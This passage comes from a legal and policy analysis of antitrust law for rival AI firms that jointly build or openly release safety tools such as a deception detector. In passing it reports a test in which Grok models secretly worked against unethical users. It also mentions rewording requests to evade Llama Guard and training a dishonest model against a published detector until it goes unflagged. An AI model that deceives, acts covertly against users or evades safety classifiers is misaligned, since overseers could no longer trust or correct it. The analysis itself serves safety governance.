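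In early December congressional leaders approved adding three measures on chip sales to China, and the final text was expected within days, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The antitrust exemption is not one of the three. Until the final text appears, reports that the exemption was put into the defence bill do not show that it will become law.

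If it was left out, the sponsors will have to introduce the bill again, because unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats will control both chambers. The bill has sponsors from both parties, including the Democrat George Whitesides, a co-chair of a new House caucus on AI safety. But lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have asked whether antitrust protection for joint safety work would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

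### What hostile states could safely share

In 2025, Ben Bucknall and colleagues asked which areas of technical safety research geopolitical rivals, such as the United States and China, could work on together. They considered whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. They found verification and shared protocols promising. Verification means ways to check another party's claims about its AI, for instance that a training run used no more computing than the developer declared. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as steps for running a test. The *Singapore Consensus* likewise looked for safety research that gives nobody much of a competitive edge, and compared it to the safety information that rival aircraft makers share.

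Bucknall and colleagues' criteria concern what a partner receives, whereas most definitions describe the project's purpose. Commercial rivals can apply the same criteria, though they can accept somewhat more risk than hostile states because they can sue one another for breach of contract. For A, B and C, sharing an agreed procedure for reporting a detector's error rates gives away almost nothing. Sharing software for reading activations gives away more, because engineers can use it to find any kind of fault in a model.

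### A scope clause for firms A, B and C

The firms could combine the four kinds of definition in a short clause. The wording is invented, and their lawyers would have to adapt it.

1. The firms will jointly develop and test a detector of deceptive answers. An answer is deceptive if it leaves the user with a false belief although the model's internal computations contain the correct information, as measured by the test in Schedule 1.
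2. Joint work includes only writing and classifying prompts that lead models to deceive, building software that presents activations in a comparable form, training detectors on each firm's own model, and reporting error rates through the independent evaluator.
3. Joint work excludes using a detector's score to train a model or to choose among its answers. It also excludes exchanging preference labels, written reasoning, reward designs, training recipes or scaffolds, and discussing training plans, release dates or prices.
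4. The firms will add a new use of the detector to the joint work only if the evaluator finds that it stays within the thresholds in Schedule 2. The evaluator will measure all added uses together.
5. If anyone on the project doubts whether a task is in scope, the firms will suspend joint work on it. Within ten working days the evaluator will decide in writing whether the detector needs the task and whether the task would mainly help product teams. If the evaluator cannot decide, the task is out of scope.
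6. Nothing in this agreement limits what a firm may research, build or release on its own, or obliges a firm to use the detector.
7. Joint work will end after 12 months unless the firms renew it following a new review.

Clause 4 has to count the gains from added uses together because small gains add up. If the firms may raise a capabilities score by at most 1 point and they add six uses worth 0.8 points each, each use is within the limit on its own, but together they could add 4.8 points. Clause 6 matters most to the firms' antitrust position because, without it, clause 3 might look like a promise among competitors not to improve their products.

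The clause excludes RLHF and the scaffold. Without the scaffold, firm C may test its detector against clumsier lies than A does, although A can still warn C that better elicitation changed the results. Clause 2 also excludes the jailbreak classifier, which has little spillover and prevents real harm. The firms would need a separate agreement for it, which they may find annoying, but a clause broad enough to cover every useful safety tool would also cover much else.

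### What still slips through

Clause 6 creates the largest gap. Each firm may use the finished detector's score as a reward in its own post-training. If all three do so, their products improve because of the joint project, even though the joint work stayed within the clause. A licence could restrict such uses, but the restriction would itself have to pass antitrust review.

The firms could also widen the project without amending the agreement, by changing how they measure deception. Suppose the test in Schedule 1 is a probe that estimates the probability that the model holds the correct information, and a false answer counts as deceptive if the estimate is above 90%. Out of 1,000 false answers, perhaps 80 qualify. If the firms lower the cutoff to 60% because better probes seem to justify it, 300 might qualify, and many of those would be ordinary mistakes by a model that was unsure. The detector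 would then find errors in general, though it would still be called a deception detector. The firms should therefore let only the evaluator change Schedule 1.

Some information gets out through permitted channels. If B's error rate jumps from 5% to 20% in one month, A can guess that B has changed its model and may be preparing a release. To reveal less, the evaluator could report quarterly or report only whether each detector still works. Engineers will also remember what they learned while comparing the three models, whatever the agreement says. If an engineer notices that A's model keeps track of intermediate results in a way that C's does not, C may eventually build a better model without anyone having copied a file.

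### Whether any definition can hold

Sceptics can argue that no drafting will fix these problems, because progress in safety and progress in capabilities are largely the same. A model that does what its user intends is both safer and more useful. This overlap grows as companies sell agents that work unsupervised, because a customer will not leave an agent alone for a day unless it is reliable. On this view, firms that define safety research are only choosing which label they prefer. They also have an interest in making the definition broad.

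Definitions can also become outdated. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November debate preferred agency guidance to a statutory exemption partly because technology could make a statute's rules obsolete, and agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily. The Schiff-Banks bill would make distillation a ground for exemption, but the term's definition is still unsettled. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes an October 2026 proposal under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would work with industry to define distillation attacks.

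An agreement only has to sort the tasks likely to come up in one project, which does not require an exact theory of safety. Most of those tasks are easy to sort. For example, a list of deceptive prompts clearly belongs in the detector project, and a release schedule does not. The 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information offers some support for this approach. Just Security's article on the Schiff-Banks bill, written by people who advised its sponsors, concedes that the 2015 law may not have changed much about what was legal, but says it made the legal position far clearer. In-house lawyers could then approve routine exchanges without a long analysis each time.

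Mistakes in applying a private scope clause also do fairly little harm. If the evaluator wrongly excludes a task, each firm can still do it alone. If the evaluator wrongly includes one, the firms have not broken the law merely by going beyond safety research, though they may have to justify the work on other grounds. Mistakes are more serious under a statutory exemption, because a company that misjudges what is "insubstantial" could lose its defence and face treble damages. People who fear faster AI development will not accept wrongly included tasks either, since the firms cannot take back a capability once they have all learned it.

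The reply therefore works for an agreement that covers a single tool for a fixed period and has someone outside the firms decide doubtful cases, but not for an open-ended alliance on "AI safety", where hard cases would soon outnumber easy ones. Time limits matter more than careful wording here. If firms A, B and C had signed their 2019 agreement on harmlessness training for only one year, they would have had to reconsider it in 2020, before RLHF entered a commercial product.

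## Releasing a safety tool openly instead of developing it jointly

Firms need a scope clause only if they work together. Firm A could instead build a deception detector with its own staff, publish the code and let firms B and C decide whether to use it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, and A can give its software away without agreeing to anything with B or C. If B adopts the detector because it works well, B is also acting on its own, even though both firms end up with the same tool.

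### Where independent action ends

A would publish under a licence, which is a kind of agreement with everyone who uses the code, so a court would look at what the licence restricts. In *Wallace v. IBM* (2006), Daniel Wallace wanted to sell an operating system that would compete with Linux, which IBM and other companies help to develop and anyone may copy for free. He claimed that the companies had used the Linux licence to fix the price at zero. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim. Low prices harm buyers if a seller drives out its competitors and then charges more, which could not happen here because the licence required later versions to stay free.

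Permissive licences, which let users do almost anything with the code, give no such guarantee. A could sell an improved detector later, although the published version would remain free. A company with monopoly power can break section 2 of the Sherman Act by acting alone, so a dominant developer would need separate legal advice before giving away a tool that a start-up sells.

Coordinated releases involve an agreement between the firms, as when A promises to publish its detector in March if B publishes a test set. Customers gain from that exchange, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. The firms would take a much greater legal risk if they agreed to publish one detector together and stop improving their private ones. Matching release dates are weak evidence of an agreement without contact between the firms, though plaintiffs can also use public statements as evidence, as in *Buist*.

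Shared maintenance also brings rivals into contact. The UK AI Security Institute says more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, its software for testing models. A public code repository is a fairly safe place for competitors to meet, because everyone can read what they write. Private meetings between maintainers are riskier. An engineer who asks for a feature to support an unreleased model may reveal what the model does and when it will come out.

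A tool can also become a standard without anyone planning it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, adopted Inspect after a three-month trial. It argued in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that the benefits grow as more developers use the same framework, partly because they can exchange tests in a common format. Each new user makes competing frameworks less attractive. This is ordinary competition if everyone chooses freely, but an agreement to reject results from other frameworks would exclude their makers.

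In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the Society liable for an abuse of its safety code for boilers. An executive of a leading maker of boiler safety devices helped run the committee responsible for the code. He and the committee's chairman arranged for the Society to issue a letter implying that a new competitor's device was unsafe, and the leading maker's salespeople showed the letter to customers. Firms that hand a tool to a nonprofit therefore still need rules about who decides what counts as safe.

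### What developers and governments have released

Most of the main releases use permissive licences. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the code if they keep the copyright notice. AISI chose it for Inspect, according to Interoperable Europe, an EU portal on public-sector software. The Rundown AI's *Petri at a glance* lists the same licence for Petri, Anthropic's tool for finding harmful behaviour in models. The Apache 2.0 licence is similar but also gives users permission under the contributors' patents.

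Meta's licence for Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe requests and answers, is more restrictive. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the underlying Llama model, including some of Meta's largest competitors, need Meta's permission to use Llama Guard.

| Release | Publisher and date | Licence | Evidence of use by rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | AISI, May 2024 | MIT | xAI ran hacking tests on it, and frontier developers contributed to it |
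| Petri | Anthropic, October 2025 | MIT | xAI built an internal tool from it |
| Circuit-tracing code | Anthropic, May 2025 | Open source | It runs on other companies' open-weight models, but there is little evidence that rivals use it on their main products |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI, October 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Discord and others tested it, but they do not build frontier models |
| Llama Guard | Meta, December 2023 | Meta's own | Nvidia fine-tuned a version and published it |
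| ROOST, a nonprofit that supports open safety tools | Founded February 2025 | Varies by tool | OpenAI and Google were among its first backers |

An Inspect test consists of a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a program that scores the result. xAI (now called SpaceXAI) used Inspect to test its model Grok 4 on 40 hacking challenges, and the model solved 43% of them, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). Researchers in China also used Inspect for the agent tests in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, but counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Under that rule, a model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass 67% of the time. Using the same software therefore doesn't make two developers' scores comparable unless they also use the same settings.

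In Petri, an auditor model invents a situation and converses with the model under test, and a judge model scores the conversation. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) tested 14 frontier models with 111 starting instructions. The strongest evidence that a rival has adopted Petri is in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which describes "an internal tool built off of Petri 2.0". xAI used it to test whether Grok would secretly work against a user whose aims were highly unethical. Grok 4.20 did so in 14% of cases, compared with 22% for Grok 4.1. xAI wrote its own scenarios and modified the software, so Anthropic cannot directly compare these rates with its own.

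OpenAI's use of Petri is less clear. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, used it to check a method for removing harmful examples from training data. Multiple-choice tests suggested that the method often made models safer, but tests with Petri showed little advantage over keeping all the data. Only one of the four researchers works at OpenAI, so the study doesn't establish that OpenAI uses Petri on its products.

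Anthropic's open-source circuit-tracing library helps researchers map how a model reaches an answer. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the library as a collaboration between members of the company's fellowship programme and Decode Research, an interpretability group. According to *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), the developers tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters, which are probably far smaller than frontier models.

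gpt-oss-safeguard reads a written policy and a piece of text, then decides whether the text breaks the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says it grew out of an internal tool that checks the output of the company's own products. OpenAI worked on the release with ROOST for months, and the two wrote its user guide together. McKay's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that ROOST had raised $27 million. The release was OpenAI's own decision, but it took place within an organisation funded by rivals, including Google.

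Llama Guard shows how a competitor can use published safety data without negotiating for it. Meta took the opening prompts from Anthropic's public harmlessness data, discarded the answers and had a Llama model write new ones, much as firms A, B and C would with their shared prompts.

### Open release compared with a joint project

Open release is usually faster than joint development. xAI reported using Petri 2.0 less than 11 weeks after Anthropic published it, and the two companies did not need to negotiate who would own the results. Open release also avoids the complaint that a group of large firms has kept a useful tool from smaller ones.

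A joint project may produce a better detector, because firm A has only its own models and data. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and three firms can collect such examples faster than one. An openly released tool, however, benefits from outside criticism. In October 2026, *Audit tools of the trade* tested whether Petri's auditor would find more bad behaviour if given extra material, such as a code base. In some cases it found less. A closed group might have taken much longer to notice this weakness.

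Rivals can run a published tool without showing one another anything. Anthropic says that Petri 3.0, released in 2026, lets a developer test a model with the real instructions and scaffold from its product. By contrast, in Anthropic and OpenAI's 2025 exercise, Anthropic's auditing agent had to hold thousands of simulated conversations with OpenAI's models. Because the scenarios in a public test can end up in training data, developers need private ones as well.

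A firm that publishes a tool gives up most control over it. longform.social's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* praises gpt-oss-safeguard as a shared resource "that can never be withdrawn or rolled back". That permanence is also the main objection to releasing something dangerous. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* describes the model as unsuitable for uses outside safety, but the Apache licence does not forbid them. Partners in a joint project can write limits on use into their contract and let access expire.

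Open release also spreads any capabilities gain to every developer. A model that judges text against written rules can select polite or well-written training examples as easily as safe ones. Developers could also use some of Inspect's coding and reasoning tests as training material. A joint project limits these gains to its members, which eases concerns about a faster race but adds to concerns that a few companies will dominate.

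Open release also helps hostile users. Someone who wants help with a crime can run Llama Guard on their own computer and reword a request until the classifier accepts it. A developer could also train a dishonest model against a published deception detector until the detector no longer flagged the model.

### The dispute over publishing

Some safety researchers think that findings that could advance capabilities should stay private. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, announced in 2018 that it would keep much of its new research private by default. Supporters of this policy point out that publication is irreversible and helps the least careful developers. They add that researchers are poor judges of their own work's commercial value, as the history of RLHF suggests.

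Others reply that secrecy mostly hurts outside researchers. A large developer can employ its own interpretability team, but a university group depends on published methods. Nobody outside a company can check a safety claim based on a secret test. Published interpretability work has led to only modest capability gains, which also supports their case.

In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed a compromise for interpretability research. Researchers would publish work with little potential to advance capabilities, and would show riskier work to a small group of trusted people and organisations first. This creates an antitrust problem if the trusted group consists of employees of the leading developers, because competing companies would then be privately sharing technical information that smaller competitors don't receive.

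Another disagreement is over whether releasing a safety tool openly makes misuse easier. Software researchers often publish security flaws so that the software's owner can fix them. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 that this reasoning may not carry over to AI, where weaknesses may be harder to fix once revealed. But keeping a tool secret doesn't reliably protect it. In 2024 Neal Mangaokar and colleagues found a way to get harmful answers past classifiers like Llama Guard that worked even in tests where the attacker had no access to the classifier.

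The two sides need to estimate how many cases a detector would stop if it were private or public, and how much damage each kind of case does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that assistants give 1,000 deceptive answers, of which hostile people engineered 50. If A, B and C keep their detector private and account for 60% of each kind, a detector that catches 90% stops 513 ordinary cases and 27 engineered ones. If they publish it and every developer uses it, it stops 855 ordinary cases, but attackers learn to evade it and it catches only 20% of the engineered ones, or 10. Publication therefore stops 342 more ordinary cases and 17 fewer engineered ones, which prevents more harm unless an engineered case does more than about 20 times as much damage as an ordinary one. The difference in damage would probably exceed that ratio for a filter for weapons requests, but not for a detector of flattery.

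### Choosing a route for each component

A firm should publish a safety tool alone if it can build it from its own material, the tool will still work once it is public, and the likely misuse and capabilities gain are small. It should use a neutral host if the work requires secrets from several firms but each needs only a result, or if a test has to stay hidden. A joint project is worth its risks only if the firms' engineers have to examine one another's material to solve a serious problem. Material that fits none of these descriptions should stay inside the firm.

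Neutral hosts already do some of this work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of risks from the AI agents they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a statement that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, so that other developers would see the tool's results as neutral. But hosts differ in their independence. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* reports that Meta tested its Muse Spark model with a framework from the university and Scale AI. Meta owns a large stake in Scale AI.

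| Component | Route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General software for reading activations | Firm A publishes it alone | A can build it on open-weight models, and similar tools are already public |
| Categories of attack | Each firm publishes its own | They reveal little and help smaller developers |
| 45,000 opening prompts | Neutral host, then publication | Each firm can fix its model before attackers see prompts that still work |
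| 5,000 hidden test conversations | Neutral host | The test fails if anyone trains on it |
| Detector trained on one firm's model | That firm keeps it | It may not work on other models, and publication would help attackers evade it |
| Trying one firm's detector on another's model | Joint project | Engineers may need to examine both models to explain a failure |
| Preference labels, written reasoning and recipes for training a deceptive model | Each firm keeps its own | They help product teams or could be dangerous if stolen |
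| Limit of 2% deceptive answers | Each firm announces its own limit, if it wants one | A shared limit would be a joint restraint |

Before the firms begin the joint part, A could try moving a detector between two open-weight models and publish the result. If the detector fails even when the models are similar, there is little reason to open up B's model. If it works, A, B and C would have evidence that a joint trial is worthwhile, and they could limit the trial to features of their own models that the public experiment could not cover.

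## Who may use the results, and for what

If A's detector works on B's model, firms A, B and C will each have an adapted detector, along with a method for adapting a detector to a different model. Their scope clause lets each firm use the finished detector as it likes, including as a reward in post-training. A partner that dislikes this could ask for a field-of-use restriction, a licence term that limits a technology to stated purposes. The obvious one to propose is "safety use only". Competition law is fairly tolerant of field-of-use limits, but a safety-only limit differs from the usual kind, and a partner's use of an AI method is unusually hard to police.

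### From joint findings to joint products

Competition authorities worry less about rivals that do research together and then compete to use the results than about rivals that also exploit the results jointly, by making, selling or licensing together what they developed. The European Commission wrote in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors that research agreements without joint exploitation rarely harm competition unless they restrict innovation itself. Joint production or distribution can do more harm, mainly through higher prices or lower output where a partner has market power. The Commission considers partners unlikely to shut out competitors if they exploit their results only by licensing them to outsiders.

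If A, B and C each build the detector into their own assistants, they still set their own prices and look for their own customers. If they sell it to banks through a joint company, they have to agree on a price, and the company's staff will learn which banks use which assistant.

A joint company could also raise prices without anyone discussing them. Suppose it charges each firm $1 for every 1,000 answers it checks and splits the fees equally among the three. If A wins a customer from B, A takes over B's payment of $1 per 1,000 answers, but A's share of the fees stays the same because the total has not changed. B and C face the same extra cost when they win customers, so all three have a reason to compete less hard, even though all the money returns to them. A flat annual fee would avoid this.

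### The European exemption for joint research

The EU's block exemption for research, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023), covers both joint research and joint exploitation. It runs until 30 June 2035, according to Mondaq's *The new block exemption regulation and horizontal guidelines* (2023). An agreement that meets its conditions needs no further assessment under Article 101 unless an authority withdraws the exemption.

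The 25% limit on competitors' combined market share concerns existing products that the results could improve, substitute or replace, so the detector's purpose matters. If it only alerts human reviewers to deceptive answers, the firms could argue that it meets an entirely new demand, and research of that kind has no share limit. If A plans to use the score to make its assistant more accurate, the detector improves a product that all three firms sell. If they held 15%, 12% and 8% of the market for assistants, their combined 35% share would put them outside the exemption. Even if the detector only alerts reviewers, an authority might argue that an assistant with fewer deceptive answers is an improved product.

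If the partners exploit the results separately, the exemption lasts as long as the research. If they exploit them jointly and were within the limit when they signed, it lasts for seven years after the product first goes on sale in the EU. After that, it continues until their share of the new product's market exceeds 25%, and for two calendar years after the year in which that first happens. For a detector that went on sale in 2029, the seven years would run into 2036, but the regulation expires before then.

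The agreement must give every partner full access to the final results for further research and exploitation as soon as they are available. A partner may charge for access, but not so much that the price effectively blocks it. Universities, research institutes and companies that sell research as a service may agree to use the results only for further research. A, B and C do not normally fall into any of these groups.

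Partners that exploit the results separately must share any existing know-how that the others need to do so. If the adapted detector worked only with one of A's secret training recipes, A would have to let B and C use the recipe, even though their scope clause excludes recipes from the joint work. The firms should check for such dependencies before they sign.

An agreement loses all protection if it contains a restriction that the regulation calls hardcore. These restrictions include price-fixing, most limits on output and several limits on sales, according to *New Block Exemption For R&D Agreements* (Gavin, 2023). Some other terms lose only their own protection, if the firms can separate them from the rest of the agreement.

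| Term in the agreement | Effect on the exemption |
|---|---|
| After the project, no partner may research deception detectors alone or with a university | The whole agreement loses it |
| During the project, no partner may research an unconnected subject, such as speech recognition | The whole agreement loses it |
| The partners fix the price at which each sells its own version | The whole agreement loses it |
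| After the project, no partner may challenge another's patents on the detector | Only this term loses it |
| No partner may license the detector to outsiders, and none of them sells it | Only this term loses it |
| In a joint sales plan, A adapts the detector for medical assistants and B for coding agents | The term can keep it |

A, B and C are most likely to break the rule on later research, because banning such research can look like a safety measure. Suppose they worry that one firm will use what it learned to get ahead, so they agree that none of them will study dishonest reasoning for two years after the project. They would lose protection even for the harmless parts of the agreement, such as sharing test prompts. The regulation is more lenient about a ban on competing research in the same field during the joint project.

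Authorities can also withdraw the exemption even from an agreement that meets every condition. One possible ground is that the partners do not offer the results to outsiders, for example by refusing to license them, and have no objectively valid reason. Fear of misuse might be a valid reason for keeping a detector private. Gavin advises companies to document any reasons for not exploiting results, and A, B and C would need such a record if they kept a working detector off the market.

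The Commission's guidelines give an example of how it might assess an agreement above the 25% limit, with the same combined share of 35%. Two makers of a vehicle component merge their research on a better version but continue to manufacture and sell separately. Three other significant makers remain, and one of the major makers has launched a new version or upgrade in each of the last three years. The Commission thinks this venture is unlikely to restrict competition appreciably.

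The Commission reaches the opposite conclusion about two companies that are the only ones developing a new electronic component, each about 18 months from launch. They combine their work and one abandons its prototype. Although they would sell the component independently, the Commission would probably withdraw the exemption because buyers would lose a competing design. A, B and C should therefore count the other developers doing serious research on deception as carefully as they calculate their market share. According to the law firm VBB (2023), the UK exemption covers research agreements among competitors only if at least three comparable efforts by others compete with theirs.

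### Field-of-use limits

The leading US case on field-of-use limits is *General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric* (1938). A group of patent owners had licensed about fifty manufacturers to make amplifiers for private uses such as home radio, and had reserved commercial uses, including cinemas, for Western Electric and one other company. One of the fifty, the American Transformer Company, sold General Talking Pictures amplifiers for use in cinemas, and both companies knew that the licence did not allow it.

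Justice Louis Brandeis wrote for the Supreme Court that a patent owner may restrict a licensee to one field. Because the licence did not cover the sale, both companies had infringed the patents, just as if there had been no licence. The Court did not decide what would happen to a customer who bought the amplifiers in ordinary trade. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, argued that patent owners lose control of an article once someone sells it. He noted that the amplifiers were of a standard type that worked in many fields. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Court held that an authorised sale ends the patent owner's rights in the item, but it left the 1938 rule on unauthorised sales in place.

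A licence that is valid under patent law can still break antitrust law. The FTC and the Justice Department explain how they judge licences in guidelines issued in 1995 and revised in January 2017. The agencies accept that field-of-use limits can help an owner get the most from its technology. They also treat licences with these limits as partly exclusive, and Clifford Chance's *The U.S. DOJ and FTC Issue Two Updated Antitrust Guidelines* (2017) notes that even partly exclusive licences may harm competition. The agencies consider effects on future research separately from effects on current products. According to a paper by the Justice Department and the FTC, the guidelines cover not only patents but also copyright, trade secrets and know-how, which together protect most AI methods.

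The agencies' main concern is whether a licence prevents competition that would have existed without it. If A owns a detector and lets B use it only for testing, B gains something, because A could have refused altogether. If A and B own the detector together, each could otherwise use it for anything, so a promise to use it only for testing removes competition they would have had. In research markets, the agencies generally will not challenge a licence term if it is not plainly anticompetitive and at least four other independent entities have the ability and incentive to do closely competing research.

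The agencies do not appear to have replaced these guidelines in 2025 or 2026. The law firm Cadwalader called them "still current" in a memo it wrote after the agencies withdrew their separate guidelines on competitor collaboration in December 2024. The inquiry into new collaboration guidance may cover some of the same subjects, since DLA Piper (2026) lists joint licensing among the inquiry's possible topics. In its comments, the International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a think tank, asked for a safe harbour for joint research by firms with a combined market share of up to 25%, and a two-year grace period modelled on the EU's.

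On 16 April 2026 the EU adopted a new exemption for technology transfer agreements, in which one company licenses technology to another to make goods or provide services. It replaced the 2014 version on 1 May, according to the European Commission's *Technology licensing agreements* (2026). Cooley's *Europe’s New Tech-Licensing Rules* (2026) finds that the reform does not change the underlying competition logic. Osborne Clarke's *EU updates Technology Transfer Block Exemption Regulation for fast-changing digital economy* (2026) describes significant new guidance on licensing data and reports that companies with older agreements have until 30 April 2027 to comply.

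The 2026 rules would matter if A, B and C licensed their detector to a fourth developer. The research exemption covers licences the three grant each other when these are necessary for their project, but not licences to outsiders.

### Whether anyone could enforce "safety use only"

A, B and C would lack three advantages that the owners of the amplifier patents had. Those owners could detect a breach by visiting a cinema, their patents bound strangers as well as licensees, and the boundary between a cinema and a living room was clear.

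Much of what the firms learn will stay in their engineers' heads. An engineer from C who has spent a year adapting detectors will know which layers of A's and B's models hold the useful signals, and she can't forget this when she returns to work on C's next assistant. Licences often include a residuals clause, which lets staff use whatever they remember without notes, because companies know they can't prevent it. EU law offers little help, because its research exemption counts information as know-how only if someone has described it fully enough to check that it is secret and substantial.

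The firms could bar project engineers from post-training work for six months afterwards, though this would make their best people reluctant to join. The firms should not agree to stop hiring one another's engineers, because US enforcers have prosecuted such agreements as crimes.

Patents are also hard to obtain for this kind of method. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the US appeals court for patent cases held that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data is not patentable by itself. A simple probe trained to recognise deception might fail that test. Patenting the method would also make it public, and the firms would probably have moved on to another model design by the time they received the patent.

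Without a patent, the firms must rely on trade-secret law and contract. Trade-secret law does not stop a rival that discovers the method independently or works it out by studying a product it obtained legitimately. A contract binds only those who sign it. If one of A's researchers published the adaptation method, firm D could use it to improve reasoning while B and C remained bound to use it only for safety.

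Proving a breach may be the hardest part. If B uses the detector's score as a reward, the training slightly changes billions of parameters and leaves no copy of the detector in the model. B's next assistant may be noticeably more accurate, but B will also have changed its data, architecture and other rewards.

An independent body could test whether a firm had trained a model on a detector's scores by giving each firm a detector with a hidden quirk. For example, the detector might score one phrase in each of 20 equally natural pairs as slightly more honest. A model trained on those scores should come to prefer the favoured phrases. A model trained without them would prefer about half of them by chance, and would prefer 17 or more only about once in 800 times if the pairs were independent. But the quirks would make the detector slightly less accurate, and a firm could average the detector's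 scores with those of another detector or remove the pattern by further training. The test would therefore be less likely to catch a firm that was determined to evade it.

The last difficulty is that customers pay for safety. Suppose B's assistant blocks any answer that the detector flags and writes another. If 8% of answers are flagged and each attempt is independent, only 0.64% of requests will be flagged twice in a row. Blocking a deceptive answer is clearly a safety use, but it is also a way of choosing the best of several answers, which the firms left out of their joint work. B may also charge businesses extra for the feature. Forbidding this use in the licence would keep the benefit from the people it was meant to protect, while allowing it would mean accepting that safety use includes product improvement.

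The firms can reduce the ambiguity by listing permitted acts instead of purposes. A licence might allow each firm to score finished answers, alert reviewers, block answers and publish error rates, but forbid it to use the scores to train a model or select training data. Lawyers could apply that list without judging an engineer's intentions, although they would still depend on B to report what it did during training.

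### How a limit on use can restrain competition

The list of forbidden acts creates a different legal problem. If all three firms promise not to train on the detector's score, their customers lose a more accurate assistant that at least one firm might have built. By agreeing to leave this improvement unused, the firms coordinate on capabilities, which they adopted the limit to prevent.

In an ordinary field-of-use scheme, at least one company serves each field. In 1938 the owners kept the fifty manufacturers out of the cinema business, but Western Electric could still sell to cinemas. Under a safety-only licence among A, B and C, nobody would use the joint detector for general improvement, which is closer to shelving a product than to dividing up the work.

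The EU exemption might treat the promise as a limit on exploitation or as a limit on further research. Partners may restrict one another's exploitation by field of use, and the exemption's recitals state that such limits do not count as limits on output. But training an experimental model on the score looks like research, and partners cannot restrict the use of results for further research. If the promise still applies after the joint project ends, it may be a hardcore restriction. The Commission's guidelines also mention that partners could use a research agreement to restrict competition by object, for example by limiting the improvement of jointly developed technology.

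American courts would probably weigh the promise under the rule of reason if the firms needed it to make the project work. A might show that it would not lend its detector to B if B could use it to overtake A's product. Courts can accept this argument because the limit makes the collaboration possible. They would be much less receptive to the argument that faster AI progress is dangerous, for the reasons the Supreme Court gave in *Professional Engineers*. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act similarly protects limits on a partner's other research only if they are reasonably needed to prevent misuse of proprietary information.

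The Schiff-Banks bill would strengthen the firms' position if Congress passed it, because it makes limits on other uses a condition of protection. At present the safest limit is a narrow one that would cover material that one firm contributed, expire after a fixed period and exempt independently built detectors.

### Three designs for the detector

A, B and C could allow free use, sign a safety-only licence, or have an outside body run the detector without showing them how it works.

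| Design | Who gains | What the firms can verify | What an enforcer could object to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use by all partners | All three, especially a firm that could not have built the detector alone, and their customers | That each partner received the results | Fewer independent research efforts, and outsiders shut out of a useful tool |
| Safety-only licence | A firm with a lead to protect, and any partner that cheats | Downloads, staff assignments and published uses, but hardly any training uses | A joint promise to leave a product improvement unused, or a limit on later research |
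| Third party runs the detector | The operator, and customers if it publishes results | The number and type of answers submitted, and identical tests for all | Sensitive results passing through the operator, and fees or rules that exclude smaller developers |

Free use is the easiest to defend in competition law and satisfies the EU's access condition. Its drawback is that all three firms may improve their products through a project they described as safety research. They can accept this more easily if the joint result is small, as a method for adapting a detector probably is.

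Under a safety-only licence, a firm that keeps its promise gives up an improvement without knowing whether its rivals have done the same. The licence also exposes the firms to more antitrust risk than free use would.

A third party that runs the detector can check more because every answer passes through its system. A monthly test might involve 20,000 answers, while a training run might need two million, many of them different answers to the same prompt. The operator could easily notice the difference and cut the firm off. It should also return only overall error rates, because a firm could use scores for individual answers to train its own imitation of the detector.

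This works better for testing than for monitoring live conversations, because the detector reads activations. If the operator needs 4,000 activations per token at two bytes each, a 500-token answer requires four megabytes, about 2,000 times as much as its text. A firm serving 10 million answers a day would have to send the operator 40 terabytes daily, and those activations could reveal a lot about its model. The operator could instead install a sealed copy of the detector inside each firm's systems, but a firm that controls the computer has a better chance of extracting the detector or hiding how it is used.

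The third-party design also has a legal weakness in Europe. If A, B and C jointly pay the operator to develop and run the detector, this counts as joint research and exploitation, even though outsiders do the work. The firms would then need full access to the results, which the design denies them. Earlier Commission guidelines accepted that limited access could be lawful where full access was not commercially feasible, but the Commission removed that passage in 2023, according to Bristows' *The new EU R&D block exemption and guidelines*. The firms would face less legal risk if the operator developed the detector on its own initiative and sold the same service to each of them and to any other developer under separate contracts.

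For the adapted detector, a mix of designs suits A, B and C better than any single one. Each firm would own the detector trained on its own model and could use it freely, and all three could use the adaptation method. A would lend its original detector, which is its own property, to B and C for the joint trial only, with a deletion date. An independent operator would run the hidden test. B could still train its assistant on its own adapted detector, and the agreement should state this so that nobody later mistakes it for a breach.

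## Agendas, attendance and information rules

Firms A, B and C will have to meet often to try A's detector on B's model. A licence can specify who may use the detector, but it can't stop an engineer from mentioning a release date during a call, and in any lawsuit the plaintiffs would ask what the firms discussed. The firms therefore need a routine for every meeting.

### Before a meeting

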